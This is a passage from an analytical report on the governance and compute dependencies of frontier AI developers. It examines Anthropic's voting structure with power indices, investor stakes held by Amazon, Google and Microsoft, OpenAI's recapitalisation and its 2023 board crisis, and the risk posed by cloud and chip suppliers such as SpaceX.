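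| F | Founder LLC (a single share) | None | 50.1% of the total on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | On certain limited matters only |

Founder LLC is a company whose only initial members are Anthropic's seven co-founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and are supposed to know about fields such as AI safety and national security. The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Founder LLC has votes in the election of the other three.

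Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest outside shareholders. Asianet Newsable reported that a November amendment to the prospectus put their stakes after the listing at 14.7% and 13.7%, respectively. Those percentages are now slightly too high because they were calculated on the assumption that Anthropic and its founders would sell 825 million shares. They sold 980 million, and Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the banks handling the sale had exercised an option to buy another 147 million.

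Amazon's final stake in Anthropic is an estimated 14.4%, and Google's is an estimated 13.2%. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* gives Amazon's holding as 1.92 billion shares. If that was 14.7% of the company, the total used in the amendment was about 13.06 billion shares. The larger sale and the option added 302 million, bringing the total to about 13.36 billion. Google has roughly 1.77 billion shares, including some from a private placement alongside the listing, which Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) says counted toward an earlier funding commitment. The percentages are not Anthropic's own figures, but they are unlikely to be wrong by more than a few tenths of a point.

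Amazon owns more of Anthropic than the seven founders do together. The founders' holdings listed by Financial Express total about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options and other shares they don't yet own outright. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* says the reason for these shares is that the founders' economic stake alone would have given them only a limited voice once public shareholders arrived.

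### Amazon's unconverted notes

Amazon's financial interest in Anthropic is well above 14.4% because much of its investment was in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance. According to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026), the notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the investment, while the public paid $83 a share. Converting the notes is therefore worth far more than being repaid, so their value is roughly that of the shares Amazon would receive.

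Amazon has converted only some of its notes. If it converted all of them, it would hold about 3.48 billion shares, or 1.56 billion more than it does now. Conversion creates new shares, so the total would grow too:

$$\frac{3.48}{13.06 + 1.56} \approx 23.8\%$$

This matches the figure in the amendment. The larger share count after the final sale gives about 23.3%. At the listing price, the 1.56 billion shares that Amazon could still claim are worth about $129 billion.

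Amazon stopped where it did because of an ownership cap, which the filing says it "has elected not to waive". Infobae gives the cap as 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google. Amazon owns more than 14%, which is odd given its 12% cap. The cap may use a wider count of shares that includes employees' options and shares reserved for future grants. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's value at the listing price at about $1.1 trillion on existing shares and $1.5 trillion on the wider count, which would put Amazon's stake below 11%. This explanation is a guess, and the cap could also apply only to certain conversions.

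For incentive independence, 23% is the better number, because Amazon gains from Anthropic's success on its unconverted notes almost exactly as it does on its shares. Amazon already reports such gains: Fortune counted $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains from the Anthropic position in the first quarter of 2026. Amazon also trains its own models, so it has a large stake in a competitor. That stake is much less significant relative to Amazon's size, though. Asianet Newsable calculated, from the price range before the listing, that Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about 5% of Amazon's market value, or 9% to 10% with every note converted. For Google's parent, Alphabet, the figure was about 4%.

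The notes don't affect decision independence as long as they convert into Class N shares, because Amazon would have no general vote whether it held 14% or 23%.

A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share, with one vote, when its holder transfers it to an unaffiliated third party. Amazon therefore can't get votes by moving its shares to a subsidiary, but an outside buyer can get votes that Amazon never had. Amazon holds 33.9% of Class N, which implies that Class N has about 5.7 billion shares and Class A about 7.7 billion. If Amazon sold all 1.92 billion of its shares to one pension fund, the fund would own 20% of the resulting 9.6 billion or so Class A shares. Class A has 49.9% of the general vote, so the fund would have about 10%. The other Class A holders' portion of the vote would shrink by that amount. Founder LLC would still have 50.1%, because its single share carries however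 many votes are needed to make up that percentage.

### Why 50.1% of the votes is all of the power

A voter's share of the votes can be a very poor guide to their power. In 1954 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed a better measure. Imagine that the voters join a coalition one at a time, in some order, until the coalition has enough votes to win. The voter whose arrival turns it from losing to winning is pivotal. The Shapley-Shubik power index of voter $i$ is the fraction of all possible orders in which $i$ is pivotal:

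$$\phi_i = \frac{\text{number of orders in which } i \text{ is pivotal}}{n!}$$

where $n$ is the number of voters. The indices of all the voters add up to 1.

In a company whose three shareholders hold 49%, 26% and 25% of the votes, any two can pass a proposal that needs more than half, and none can pass it alone. If they add their votes one at a time, the second is therefore always pivotal. Each shareholder comes second in a third of the possible orders, so each has an index of 1/3, and the holder of 49% has no more power than the holder of 25%.

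If the largest shareholder has 50.1% of the votes and the others have 49.9% between them, a coalition wins if and only if it includes the largest shareholder. That shareholder is pivotal in every order, so its index is 1 and everybody else's is 0. Founder LLC is in this position in any vote decided by a simple majority. It doesn't matter how the other 49.9% is divided or what share of the profits its holders receive. Even if Amazon's shares carried votes, Amazon's index would still be 0 as long as Founder LLC kept its 50.1%.

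The result depends on the voting rule. If a decision needed two-thirds of the votes, and two other shareholders held 25% and 24.9%, Founder LLC could block any proposal but would need the support of one of them to pass it. Its index would fall to 2/3, and theirs would be 1/6 each.

Control also depends on who is voting. Shareholders vote on directors, mergers and changes to the company's constitution, but seldom on whether to train or release a model. Managers make those decisions, and the board can dismiss the managers. On a board of seven that decides by simple majority, four directors who vote together have an index of 1 as a group. The trust's four appointees therefore have all the formal power on the board if they vote together, while Founder LLC has all of it in the general shareholder vote. If the four wanted to delay a release and the other three directors wanted to go ahead, the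 four would win. The founders couldn't use their 50.1% to replace them, because that share doesn't count in votes on the directors whom the trust elects.

The four directors chosen by the same trustees may disagree with each other, and in practice they do not simply vote as the trustees wish. But however the board votes, the outcome does not depend on the consent of Amazon or Google, and neither the trust nor Founder LLC controls any other developer. Judged by votes alone, Anthropic counts as a separate developer in its decisions.

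A rival would also find it hard to end that separateness by buying Anthropic. Financial Express quotes Anthropic's warning in the prospectus that its structure is likely to limit unsolicited merger proposals and contests to remove directors. Anthropic presents this as a risk to investors, who might miss a chance to sell at a high price, but it is an advantage for people who don't want the number of frontier labs to fall.

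### Powers that a count of votes misses

The index treats Founder LLC as a single voter, but the LLC has seven members. Financial Express reports that each founder who remains with the company has one vote on how to use the special share. If a simple majority decides, any four founders control 50.1% of Anthropic's general vote, and each founder has an index of 1/7. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would then need the support of three of his six co-founders, one of whom is his sister. At Meta, by contrast, Mark Zuckerberg alone controls his extra votes. Anthropic's arrangement makes it harder for one person to take over the company, but an outsider could win a majority of the general vote by persuading four founders.

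The founders' power isn't permanent either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that the special share will eventually expire and that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. On the same reading, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, so employees' Class E shares could be important even though they have no economic value.

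To see how much this could change, consider a simplified case in which the trust gets its way on a question unless the founders and the employees both object. Any two of the three groups can then prevail over the third, just as with the shareholders who held 49%, 26% and 25%, and each group has an index of 1/3. The real override surely covers fewer questions, since Class E votes only on limited matters. Still, describing Anthropic as controlled by its trust, or by its founders, leaves out others who can sometimes block a decision.

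Holders of non-voting shares can still vote on some changes. Anthropic is a Delaware company, and Delaware law generally gives a class of shareholders a separate vote on any charter change that would damage the class's special rights, even if its shares are normally non-voting. Amazon holds 33.9% of Class N and Google 31.6%. Neither has a majority of the class, but together they have 65.5%, enough to block such a change. The CMA's separate reviews didn't consider joint powers of this kind, but this one seems narrow, because it protects the value of their shares and gives them no say over what Anthropic trains.

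Contracts can give investors wider powers. A *consent right* lets an investor veto particular steps, such as issuing new shares or selling the company, even if it holds no votes. Such rights are common in young companies, and investors often give them up when a company lists its shares. The consultation rights that the CMA found are weaker, because they only required Anthropic to listen. To find out whether Amazon or Google could stop a particular decision, one would have to check the current investment agreements for both kinds of right, because shareholder tables don't show either.

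Lenders can also have power over a company. Loan contracts usually contain covenants, which are promises by the borrower, such as to limit further borrowing or keep its main assets. If the borrower breaks one, the lenders may be able to demand early repayment, so a company short of cash may need their permission before it does anything drastic. Thezvi notes that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and lenders tend to ask for stricter covenants from borrowers rated below investment grade. But Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, so lenders would have trouble threatening it, at least until its much larger commitments to buy compute fall due.

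### OpenAI after its recapitalisation

OpenAI is harder to examine because it hasn't listed its shares. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had delayed its listing to address safety concerns. Without a prospectus, the public has to rely on OpenAI's announcements, Microsoft's accounts, and the terms that the attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated when OpenAI reorganised.

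That reorganisation, a recapitalisation, took effect in October 2025. Until then, investors held claims on a limited amount of profit from a business governed by a non-profit. They exchanged these claims for shares in a new company, OpenAI Group. Like Anthropic, OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Microsoft received about 27% of the company. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years.

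The Foundation has special rights to appoint every member of OpenAI Group's board and to remove directors at any time. Its index for choosing the board is therefore 1 and Microsoft's is 0, although Microsoft started with slightly more of the shares. If votes for the board followed these percentages instead, and the holders of the 47% voted as one bloc, any two of the three groups could outvote the third and each would have an index of 1/3.

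Microsoft's stake is probably now below 27%, because OpenAI has sold new shares to other investors since the recapitalisation, and each sale reduces the percentage held by anyone who doesn't buy in proportion. For example, if new investors took 15% of the enlarged company, Microsoft's stake would fall to $27\% \times 0.85 \approx 23\%$. Calculating the exact figure would require OpenAI's list of shareholders, which is private. The sales also reduce the Foundation's percentage, but not its power over the board, which comes from special rights.

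Dilution reduces Microsoft's financial interest in OpenAI. Under the equity method of accounting, that interest lowered Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025.

The Foundation's formal powers go beyond appointments. Under the terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, its Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI Group to take precautions, up to halting the release of a model. This veto matters for decision independence, and the body that holds it has no stake in a rival lab. But at the time of the recapitalisation, almost every director of the Foundation, including Altman, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, so they were largely supervising themselves. Delaware's terms gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who did not sit on the Group's board. Two such directors can object, but they can't outvote the rest of the Foundation's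 board if the others agree.

### November 2023 as a test of formal power

The non-profit's board has used its power to dismiss the chief executive once, and the dismissal lasted less than a week. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members voted to remove Altman, who was also a member. Only board members could vote on the decision, so Microsoft and OpenAI's employees each had a power index of 0.

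By the following Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to accept Microsoft's job offers unless the board resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

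On one reading, Microsoft had prevailed over the board despite being an investor with no votes. Other companies could offer the staff salaries, but Microsoft had the compute and the licence to let them continue almost the same work on the same kind of machines. The board then risked governing an organisation with no staff, whose main partner already had the rights to what the staff had built.

On the other reading, the employees won. They organised the letter themselves, and Microsoft's offer would have mattered little if they had been unwilling to leave OpenAI. Many also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal had put that deal in doubt. Some presumably also thought that the board, which had explained itself very poorly, was wrong.

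The disagreement is about whether Microsoft was replaceable. If the staff's threat would have failed without Microsoft's offer, both were necessary, and each would have been pivotal in half the orders, for an index of 1/2. If the threat would have worked with any large employer in Microsoft's place, the staff had an index of 1 and Microsoft 0. Some evidence suggests that Microsoft was replaceable. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, publicly offered to match the pay of OpenAI researchers who joined his company, and the CMA's view that Microsoft did not drive these events also supports this reading. But nobody can observe how many employees would have signed a letter that named no destination. The employees were probably indispensable, and Microsoft's offer probably made their threat much easier to believe.

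The formal majority didn't get what it wanted on either reading, although it didn't lose everything. One of the four directors, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat, while Altman did not immediately get his back and accepted an outside investigation. The board could also have held out and let OpenAI collapse. According to the employees' letter, it had told OpenAI's managers that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. But the directors didn't have the power to run OpenAI without Altman, and even a collapse might have done little more than move the work to Microsoft.

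The same limit applies to the OpenAI Foundation today and to Anthropic's trust. Either could change the directors who oversee the chief executive, but might then find that the staff preferred the chief executive. Anthropic's structure seems to partly allow for this. If thezvi is right that employees and founders can jointly overrule the trust, Anthropic's staff have a formal way to do what OpenAI's staff could do only by threatening to resign. That would make the trust's formal power weaker, but perhaps closer to the power it could use in practice.

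### What stays out of the filings

Disclosure rules don't require even a listed company to name every large investor. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't name investors who hold less than 5% and aren't selling, as Asianet Newsable points out, so Amazon and Google are the only outside holders whose stakes it lists. It therefore omits Microsoft, which bought Anthropic shares in the private placement and is also one of OpenAI's largest owners. At the listing price, an investor who isn't selling could hold almost $55 billion of Anthropic stock without being named.

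A listed company must generally file its most important contracts with the SEC, but it may black out terms that it treats as confidential and judges immaterial to investors. Such terms may still matter when deciding whether two labs count as separate. For example, a promise to tell a partner about a new model a month early would hardly affect the share price, but it could be important to that decision. A side letter can also stay unknown for a long time while a company is private, as Google's with Anthropic did.

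A company can put informal pressure on a developer without any contractual right to do so. Suppose a cloud company executive mentions to a developer's chief executive that a planned product would make the next negotiation over chips difficult, and the developer drops the plan. The developer was legally free to go ahead, and its shareholder table was accurate before and after the conversation. An outsider would need both companies' internal messages to find out about the pressure, and even those might show only that the developer had changed its priorities.

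## What cloud, chip and licence contracts let one company do to another

A hint about chips from a supplier's executive is a threat to a developer only if losing that supplier would do the developer serious harm. A developer therefore has operating independence if it could lose any one supplier and stay at the frontier.

The answer depends mostly on three quantities. One is the supplier's share $s$ of the developer's compute. The others are the notice period $N$ and the time $T$ that the developer needs to find replacement capacity and get its software running there. If $T$ is longer than $N$, the developer runs at $1-s$ of its normal compute for $T-N$ months and loses

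$$s \times (T-N)$$

months' worth of compute. An exclusive contract makes $s$ equal to 1, so the developer has nothing to run on once the notice expires.

### A supplier leaves with 90 days' notice

Suppose Alder, the invented developer from earlier, rents 40% of its compute from one supplier. The supplier ends the contract with 90 days' notice, but Alder needs 12 months to replace that compute. Alder then runs at 60% of its usual compute for about nine months and loses the equivalent of $0.4 \times 9 = 3.6$ months at full capacity.

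If progress is proportional to compute, Alder ends up 3.6 months behind where it would have been. That is close to the four-month lag Epoch AI reports between the best closed and best open-weight models, and the longest lead any developer has held since GPT-4 lasted a little over three months. So Alder would probably lose the lead if it had one, but it would stay on any list with a six-month cut-off.

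This estimate depends heavily on what Alder chooses to give up. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent at least 66% of its compute budget on training, research and internal use, and the rest on customers. If Alder had the same split and kept serving every customer, research would fall from 66% to 26% of its original compute budget. At that rate, a cut of about 60%, Alder would lose 5.4 months of research over nine months. If it instead cut off all its customers, it could keep research at about 90% of the old level but would have no income.

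Anthropic has already been through a milder shortage. When its coding tool became popular in 2025, the company lacked the compute to meet demand, so it limited free use of some products and raised prices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*. The shortage affected customers first, and Anthropic stayed at the frontier. But a shortage caused by growing demand is easier to manage than losing chips in the middle of a training run.

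Twelve months is a fairly realistic assumption for new capacity, since Anthropic told investors that it buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead. At 18 months, Alder would lose six months' worth instead of 3.6. As an example of why construction is slow, The Indian Express reports that TeraWulf, a former cryptocurrency miner building a data centre for Anthropic in New York State, had to compete for electricians with the owners of a football stadium. Anthropic is now willing to consider sites as small as 50 megawatts.

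A developer can replace computing capacity much faster if another company has idle chips. Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026 that it would use all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, with the capacity due over May and June. SpaceX could supply it because Colossus had reportedly used less than half its capacity in 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*. A developer can't count on finding another large cluster half empty, particularly if its rivals are looking too.

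The simple formula leaves out some things that make a withdrawal worse. Rivals keep growing during those nine months, and Anthropic aims to double its capacity in 2027. If the lost 40% includes the cluster training Alder's next model, that run stops. Falling behind may also cost Alder the revenue it needs to pay for new chips. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter came from models less than six months old. This figure doesn't prove that customers would leave a lab that fell behind, because many of them may have moved to the newest Claude when it appeared but would have kept paying for the old one.

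### Moving a model to different chips

A trained model is a long list of numbers, and anyone who has it can copy it to any chip. The code that runs the model quickly is much less portable. Engineers write small programs, called kernels, to fit the memory and arithmetic units of one kind of chip, and they divide the model among thousands of chips to suit the network between them. They have to do this work separately for Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The chips also round numbers slightly differently, so engineers have to check that the moved model still gives good answers and that small errors don't build up over weeks and spoil a training run.

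BCLP judges that this problem is smaller for serving a finished model than for training a new one. If so, a developer that loses a supplier could move its customers to unfamiliar chips first and keep the familiar ones for training. Developers don't publish how many engineers or months such a move takes, so any estimate of $T$ lacks important data.

Anthropic has already done much of the work needed to switch between chips. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, relaying Fortune, describes software that Anthropic built to spread its work across Trainium, TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic plausibly claims that the software lowers its costs and its dependence on any single supplier. A developer that has only used Nvidia's chips would find a move to TPUs harder, but it could avoid the problem by renting Nvidia chips from a different cloud provider.

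### Microsoft's exclusive rights over OpenAI

Until early 2025, OpenAI failed the withdrawal test because a withdrawal by Microsoft would have stopped almost everything OpenAI did. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) dates the exclusive partnership to 2019.

By November 2025, OpenAI had announced more than $1 trillion in infrastructure obligations, many of them with Oracle and SoftBank, according to WTOP News' *Anthropic, Microsoft announce new AI data center projects* (2025). It had committed to spend $250 billion with Microsoft, which is at most a quarter of the total if the total includes that sum. But these are promises about future spending, and at the time Microsoft supplied far more than a quarter of the machines OpenAI was using.

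Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models outlasted its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's compute. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI made Amazon's cloud the only outside distributor of Frontier, its platform for businesses. OpenAI also added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract for Amazon's compute. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* points out that OpenAI's commitment to Amazon appeared to conflict with the exclusive rights Microsoft still held.

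Microsoft and OpenAI settled the matter on 27 April 2026 by amending their contract. Microsoft announced that OpenAI could now serve all its products to customers on any cloud. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, while OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own through 2030, up to a cap.

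This is one of the few public cases where a developer wanted something that a partner had a contractual right to refuse. OpenAI got what it wanted, but Microsoft was compensated for agreeing. Investors thought Microsoft had lost more than it gained, and its shares fell about 3% that day while Amazon's and Alphabet's rose slightly. OpenAI also did not act as if it feared that Microsoft would cut it off. It signed the Amazon deal before it had Microsoft's permission, presumably because it either expected Microsoft to agree or thought it could structure the deal to avoid the exclusive rights.

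Under the old contract, some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. The Next Web reports that the amendment removed this clause. (It describes the judgement about AGI as Microsoft's, but the terms the companies announced in October 2025 gave it to a panel of independent experts.) OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* confirms that the revenue payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI can sell through whomever it likes, but a technical breakthrough would no longer release it from those payments.

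One remaining term requires OpenAI's products to ship first on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. Read literally, the exception applies only if both conditions hold, so Microsoft could delay a launch by choosing not to support a product it was able to support. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) paraphrases the exception as "unable or unwilling", which would leave Microsoft no such power. That is probably the intended meaning, but the difference matters for decision independence, and only the full contract could settle which reading is correct.

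### Does a licence make Microsoft a developer?

Microsoft's licence from OpenAI lets it build OpenAI's models into its own products and sell access to them, so it can offer customers frontier models without having to train any.

If OpenAI stopped work tomorrow, Microsoft could keep serving OpenAI's latest model, and customers would hardly notice at first. But the model would stay the same while other developers improved theirs. On Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, Microsoft would be about 7 points behind after six months. It might do better if it hired OpenAI's staff, but without them, the licence would let it replace OpenAI for perhaps half a year. BCLP notes that Microsoft loses its rights to some of OpenAI's research-related intellectual property before the partnership ends, which would make it harder for Microsoft to train a successor.

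A licensed copy of OpenAI's model does not provide an independent check on OpenAI, but Microsoft could refuse to sell a model it considered dangerous. Before April 2026, a refusal would have closed the main cloud channel for OpenAI's models. The April 2026 amendment lets OpenAI sell through Amazon or Google instead, which makes OpenAI more independent but removes a possible check on it.

Crediting Microsoft with OpenAI's scores would be misleading, so it makes sense to judge Microsoft by the models it trains itself. Microsoft develops models that compete with Anthropic's, but it appears in none of the 2026 rankings described earlier.

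### Anthropic's many suppliers

Anthropic doesn't disclose how much of its compute comes from each supplier. Cape Fear Advisors point out in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that the suppliers' accounts include the Google and Amazon deals only in larger totals. But the October prospectus gives the size and length of each large contract, which allows a rough estimate. The table spreads each sum evenly over the contract's term, except for SpaceX, where it uses the full monthly rate.

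| Supplier | Main chips | Total | Per year | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | $37 billion | 36% |
| Broadcom | Google TPUs | $161.2 billion | $32 billion | 31% |
| Google | Google TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | $16 billion | 15% |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | $11 billion | 11% |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | $7 billion | 7% |

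The annual total of $103 billion matches an estimate by Tom's Hardware. No supplier has a majority, but SpaceX's 36% is close to the 40% in the invented case. SpaceX's real share could be higher in early 2027, because much of the Broadcom equipment will arrive later. At full delivery, SpaceX will charge Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month, compared with about $1.9 billion a month for all of Anthropic's compute in the second quarter of 2026.

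The table may overstate SpaceX's share, because it omits several smaller suppliers and because a dollar may buy more computing on TPUs than on Nvidia's chips. Colossus 1 provides a little over 300 megawatts, less than a tenth of the 3.5 gigawatts that two people with knowledge of Anthropic's plans told The Indian Express to expect in 2026. Anthropic has since also rented part of the larger Colossus 2, which brings SpaceX's share of the electricity above a tenth.

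The table also makes Anthropic look more diversified than it is. Broadcom and Google are separate suppliers, but both provide TPUs, which Google designs with Broadcom's help. Together they make up almost half of the annual total. If Google stopped maintaining the software for TPUs, or fell out with Broadcom, both sources would be at risk.

CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, based on an earlier draft of the prospectus, reports that Anthropic couldn't cancel about 80% of its commitments or had to pay regardless of use. By November, its total commitments had reached $895.4 billion through 2045. If Anthropic spends less with Google than it promised, it must pay Google the difference. Such terms make it expensive for Anthropic to leave a supplier after a dispute, and they could bankrupt it if its revenue stopped growing.

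Anthropic's promise to pay a supplier does not by itself oblige the supplier to deliver. CNA reports that neither Anthropic nor Broadcom can cancel their contract except after a default. The published terms of the cloud contracts mostly cover when Anthropic may leave. The suppliers are presumably bound too, and one that broke its contract would owe damages, but damages would not themselves provide the compute to train a model. Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers' compute might be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated".

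Amazon and Google also sell Claude through their clouds. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that these channels accounted for 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales, about $2.16 billion. Anthropic paid the platforms roughly $351 million in fees, or 16 cents per dollar of those sales. The two companies can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, even though both sell models of their own.

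If one cloud company stopped selling Claude, Anthropic wouldn't lose all of those customers, because they could buy directly from Anthropic or through another cloud. In May 2026 GIC, a Singaporean state fund that invests in Anthropic, published Anthropic's statement that Claude was the first frontier model on all three of the largest clouds. But many companies prefer to buy through a cloud that already has their data and billing details, and some wouldn't bother to switch. The greater danger is that Anthropic could lose compute and sales in the same month over one quarrel. A calculation based only on compute would leave out the lost sales. The 47% figure may be out of date, though, since Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was more than three times its revenue for all of 2025.

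Anthropic is trying to rely less on suppliers that compete with it. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and has other companies provide the land, electricity and buildings. This removes the cloud provider, but Anthropic still needs others to make the chips and run the buildings.

### SpaceX as a landlord to its rivals

SpaceX has owned xAI, which makes the Grok models, since February 2026. In May, SpaceX agreed to rent compute to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported. The companies expanded the deal several times, and by October the full price was $3.1 billion a month.

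After the initial periods run out in January and March 2027, either company can terminate each contract with 90 days' notice. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) calculates that the contracts could end in late April and late June 2027 at the earliest.

SpaceX asked for the short term. According to NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026), Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" but added that if compute became very scarce, "we might need it back at some point". A shortage would be the worst time for Anthropic to lose the compute, because it would need longer to find other chips, while SpaceX could easily use the ones it took back or rent them to somebody else. Musk later said he expected Anthropic to stay and that it wanted far more capacity, but this was not a commitment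 by either company.

Google also rents compute from SpaceX. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* cites a regulatory filing that lists a price of $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, although the New York Times estimated about $800 million. After 31 December 2026, either side can give 90 days' notice to end the contract. Google has its own chips and data centres, so it would almost certainly pass the withdrawal test. It still rents from a competitor, which suggests that compute is scarce.

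These rents could also give SpaceX a reason to stop competing. At the full rates, Anthropic and Google will pay it about $4 billion a month, or $12 billion a quarter. By comparison, Anthropic, which has some of the best models in the world, had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Using the rented chips for Grok instead would make financial sense only if SpaceX expected that to add more than $12 billion a quarter in value. Grok currently trails competing models, so most owners in SpaceX's position would choose the rent.

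*SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) presents SpaceX's cuts to its AI products as part of a turn towards leasing compute. In August 2026 Musk reportedly renamed a group chat of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete" and told staff that revenue per GPU mattered more than benchmark scores. SpaceX ended its AI companions project in September. In November it disbanded the 60-person team behind Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, and the head of its AI division told employees that they were falling behind Anthropic.

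The cuts are weaker evidence of an exit than they first seem. Companions and image generation are side products for a lab that wants the most capable general model, and SpaceX moved engineers from another project to work on Grok's core abilities. A lab determined to catch up might do the same. SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes, described training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while renting part of the site to Anthropic. The spare capacity in 2025 also suggests that SpaceX was short of something other than chips, perhaps good researchers or ideas. If so, the leases did little to hold Grok back.

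A developer that rents its chips to Anthropic can stop developing frontier models without anybody buying it or ordering it to stop. The chips would keep running and Anthropic would have one more supplier, but there would be one fewer developer able to refuse or correct the others. The developer could take its chips back in only 90 days, but rebuilding a research team that had dispersed would take much longer.

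### Suppliers that need their customers

SpaceX and Anthropic depend on each other. Business Today's *SpaceX's AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* reports that one customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and that Bloomberg's source identified the customer as Anthropic. Another unnamed customer provided 16.6%. That customer may well not be Google, whose lease began only in October.

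A supplier that gets a third of its revenue from one customer has good reason to keep it, but less so if it can rent the same capacity to someone else. Nvidia chips are easy to rent out again because most AI software already runs on them. TPUs are harder to place with a new customer because fewer companies use them, as an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA observed. This leaves Broadcom unusually exposed. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* reports that Broadcom has guaranteed part of the financing for Anthropic's equipment and could owe about $43 billion if Anthropic failed to pay. Broadcom therefore has little to gain from threatening Anthropic, whereas SpaceX could do so at less risk to itself, at least when chips are scarce.

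Amazon and Google have a further reason not to withdraw service from Anthropic, since they own large stakes in it. Mutual dependence discourages deliberate withdrawal, but if a supplier goes bankrupt, loses a data centre or receives a government order, only spare capacity elsewhere protects the lab.

Spreading compute among several suppliers gives some of that protection. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. A developer with one supplier has a 5% chance of losing all its compute. A developer with four equal suppliers has an 18.5% chance of losing at least one, but only a 1.4% chance of losing two or more, and with them at least half its compute. Both developers lose 5% of their compute on average, but the second is much more likely to stay at the frontier because it rarely loses half or more at once.

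That calculation does not hold if the suppliers fail together, which a disruption to chip manufacturing could cause. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's most advanced GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and AMD's GPUs, so a developer that uses all four still depends on one manufacturer. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic names its dependence on TSMC as a significant vulnerability and lists natural disasters, power failures, trade restrictions and tension with China as possible causes of an interruption.

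If TSMC stopped production, existing chips would keep working, so no developer would lose 40% of its compute overnight. But almost no developer could keep adding capacity, and the frontier would advance more slowly. Developers might keep their relative positions, with an advantage for those that had already received their chips. If one of them then failed for another reason, the rest would have few spare chips to take over its work. Developers that use chips from another manufacturer, as some Chinese labs partly do with Huawei's, would be less affected, though they are already further behind.

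Nvidia poses a different risk because it could sell fewer chips to one developer while supplying the rest, and only that developer would fall behind. Google is the best protected because it designs its own chips, and Anthropic has some protection because it already uses Google's chips. A developer that uses only Nvidia's chips would depend on a supplier it couldn't replace, even if it rented those chips from ten clouds.

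## Whether shared investors make rival labs act alike

Nvidia owns shares in several of the labs that buy its chips, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft have also invested in both labs and sell them compute. An investor with money in two rivals may want them to compete less, and has little to gain when one exposes the other's mistakes. Economists have argued for decades about whether such preferences change what companies do.

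### Who has money in more than one lab

Four technology companies hold the largest known stakes that connect American frontier developers.

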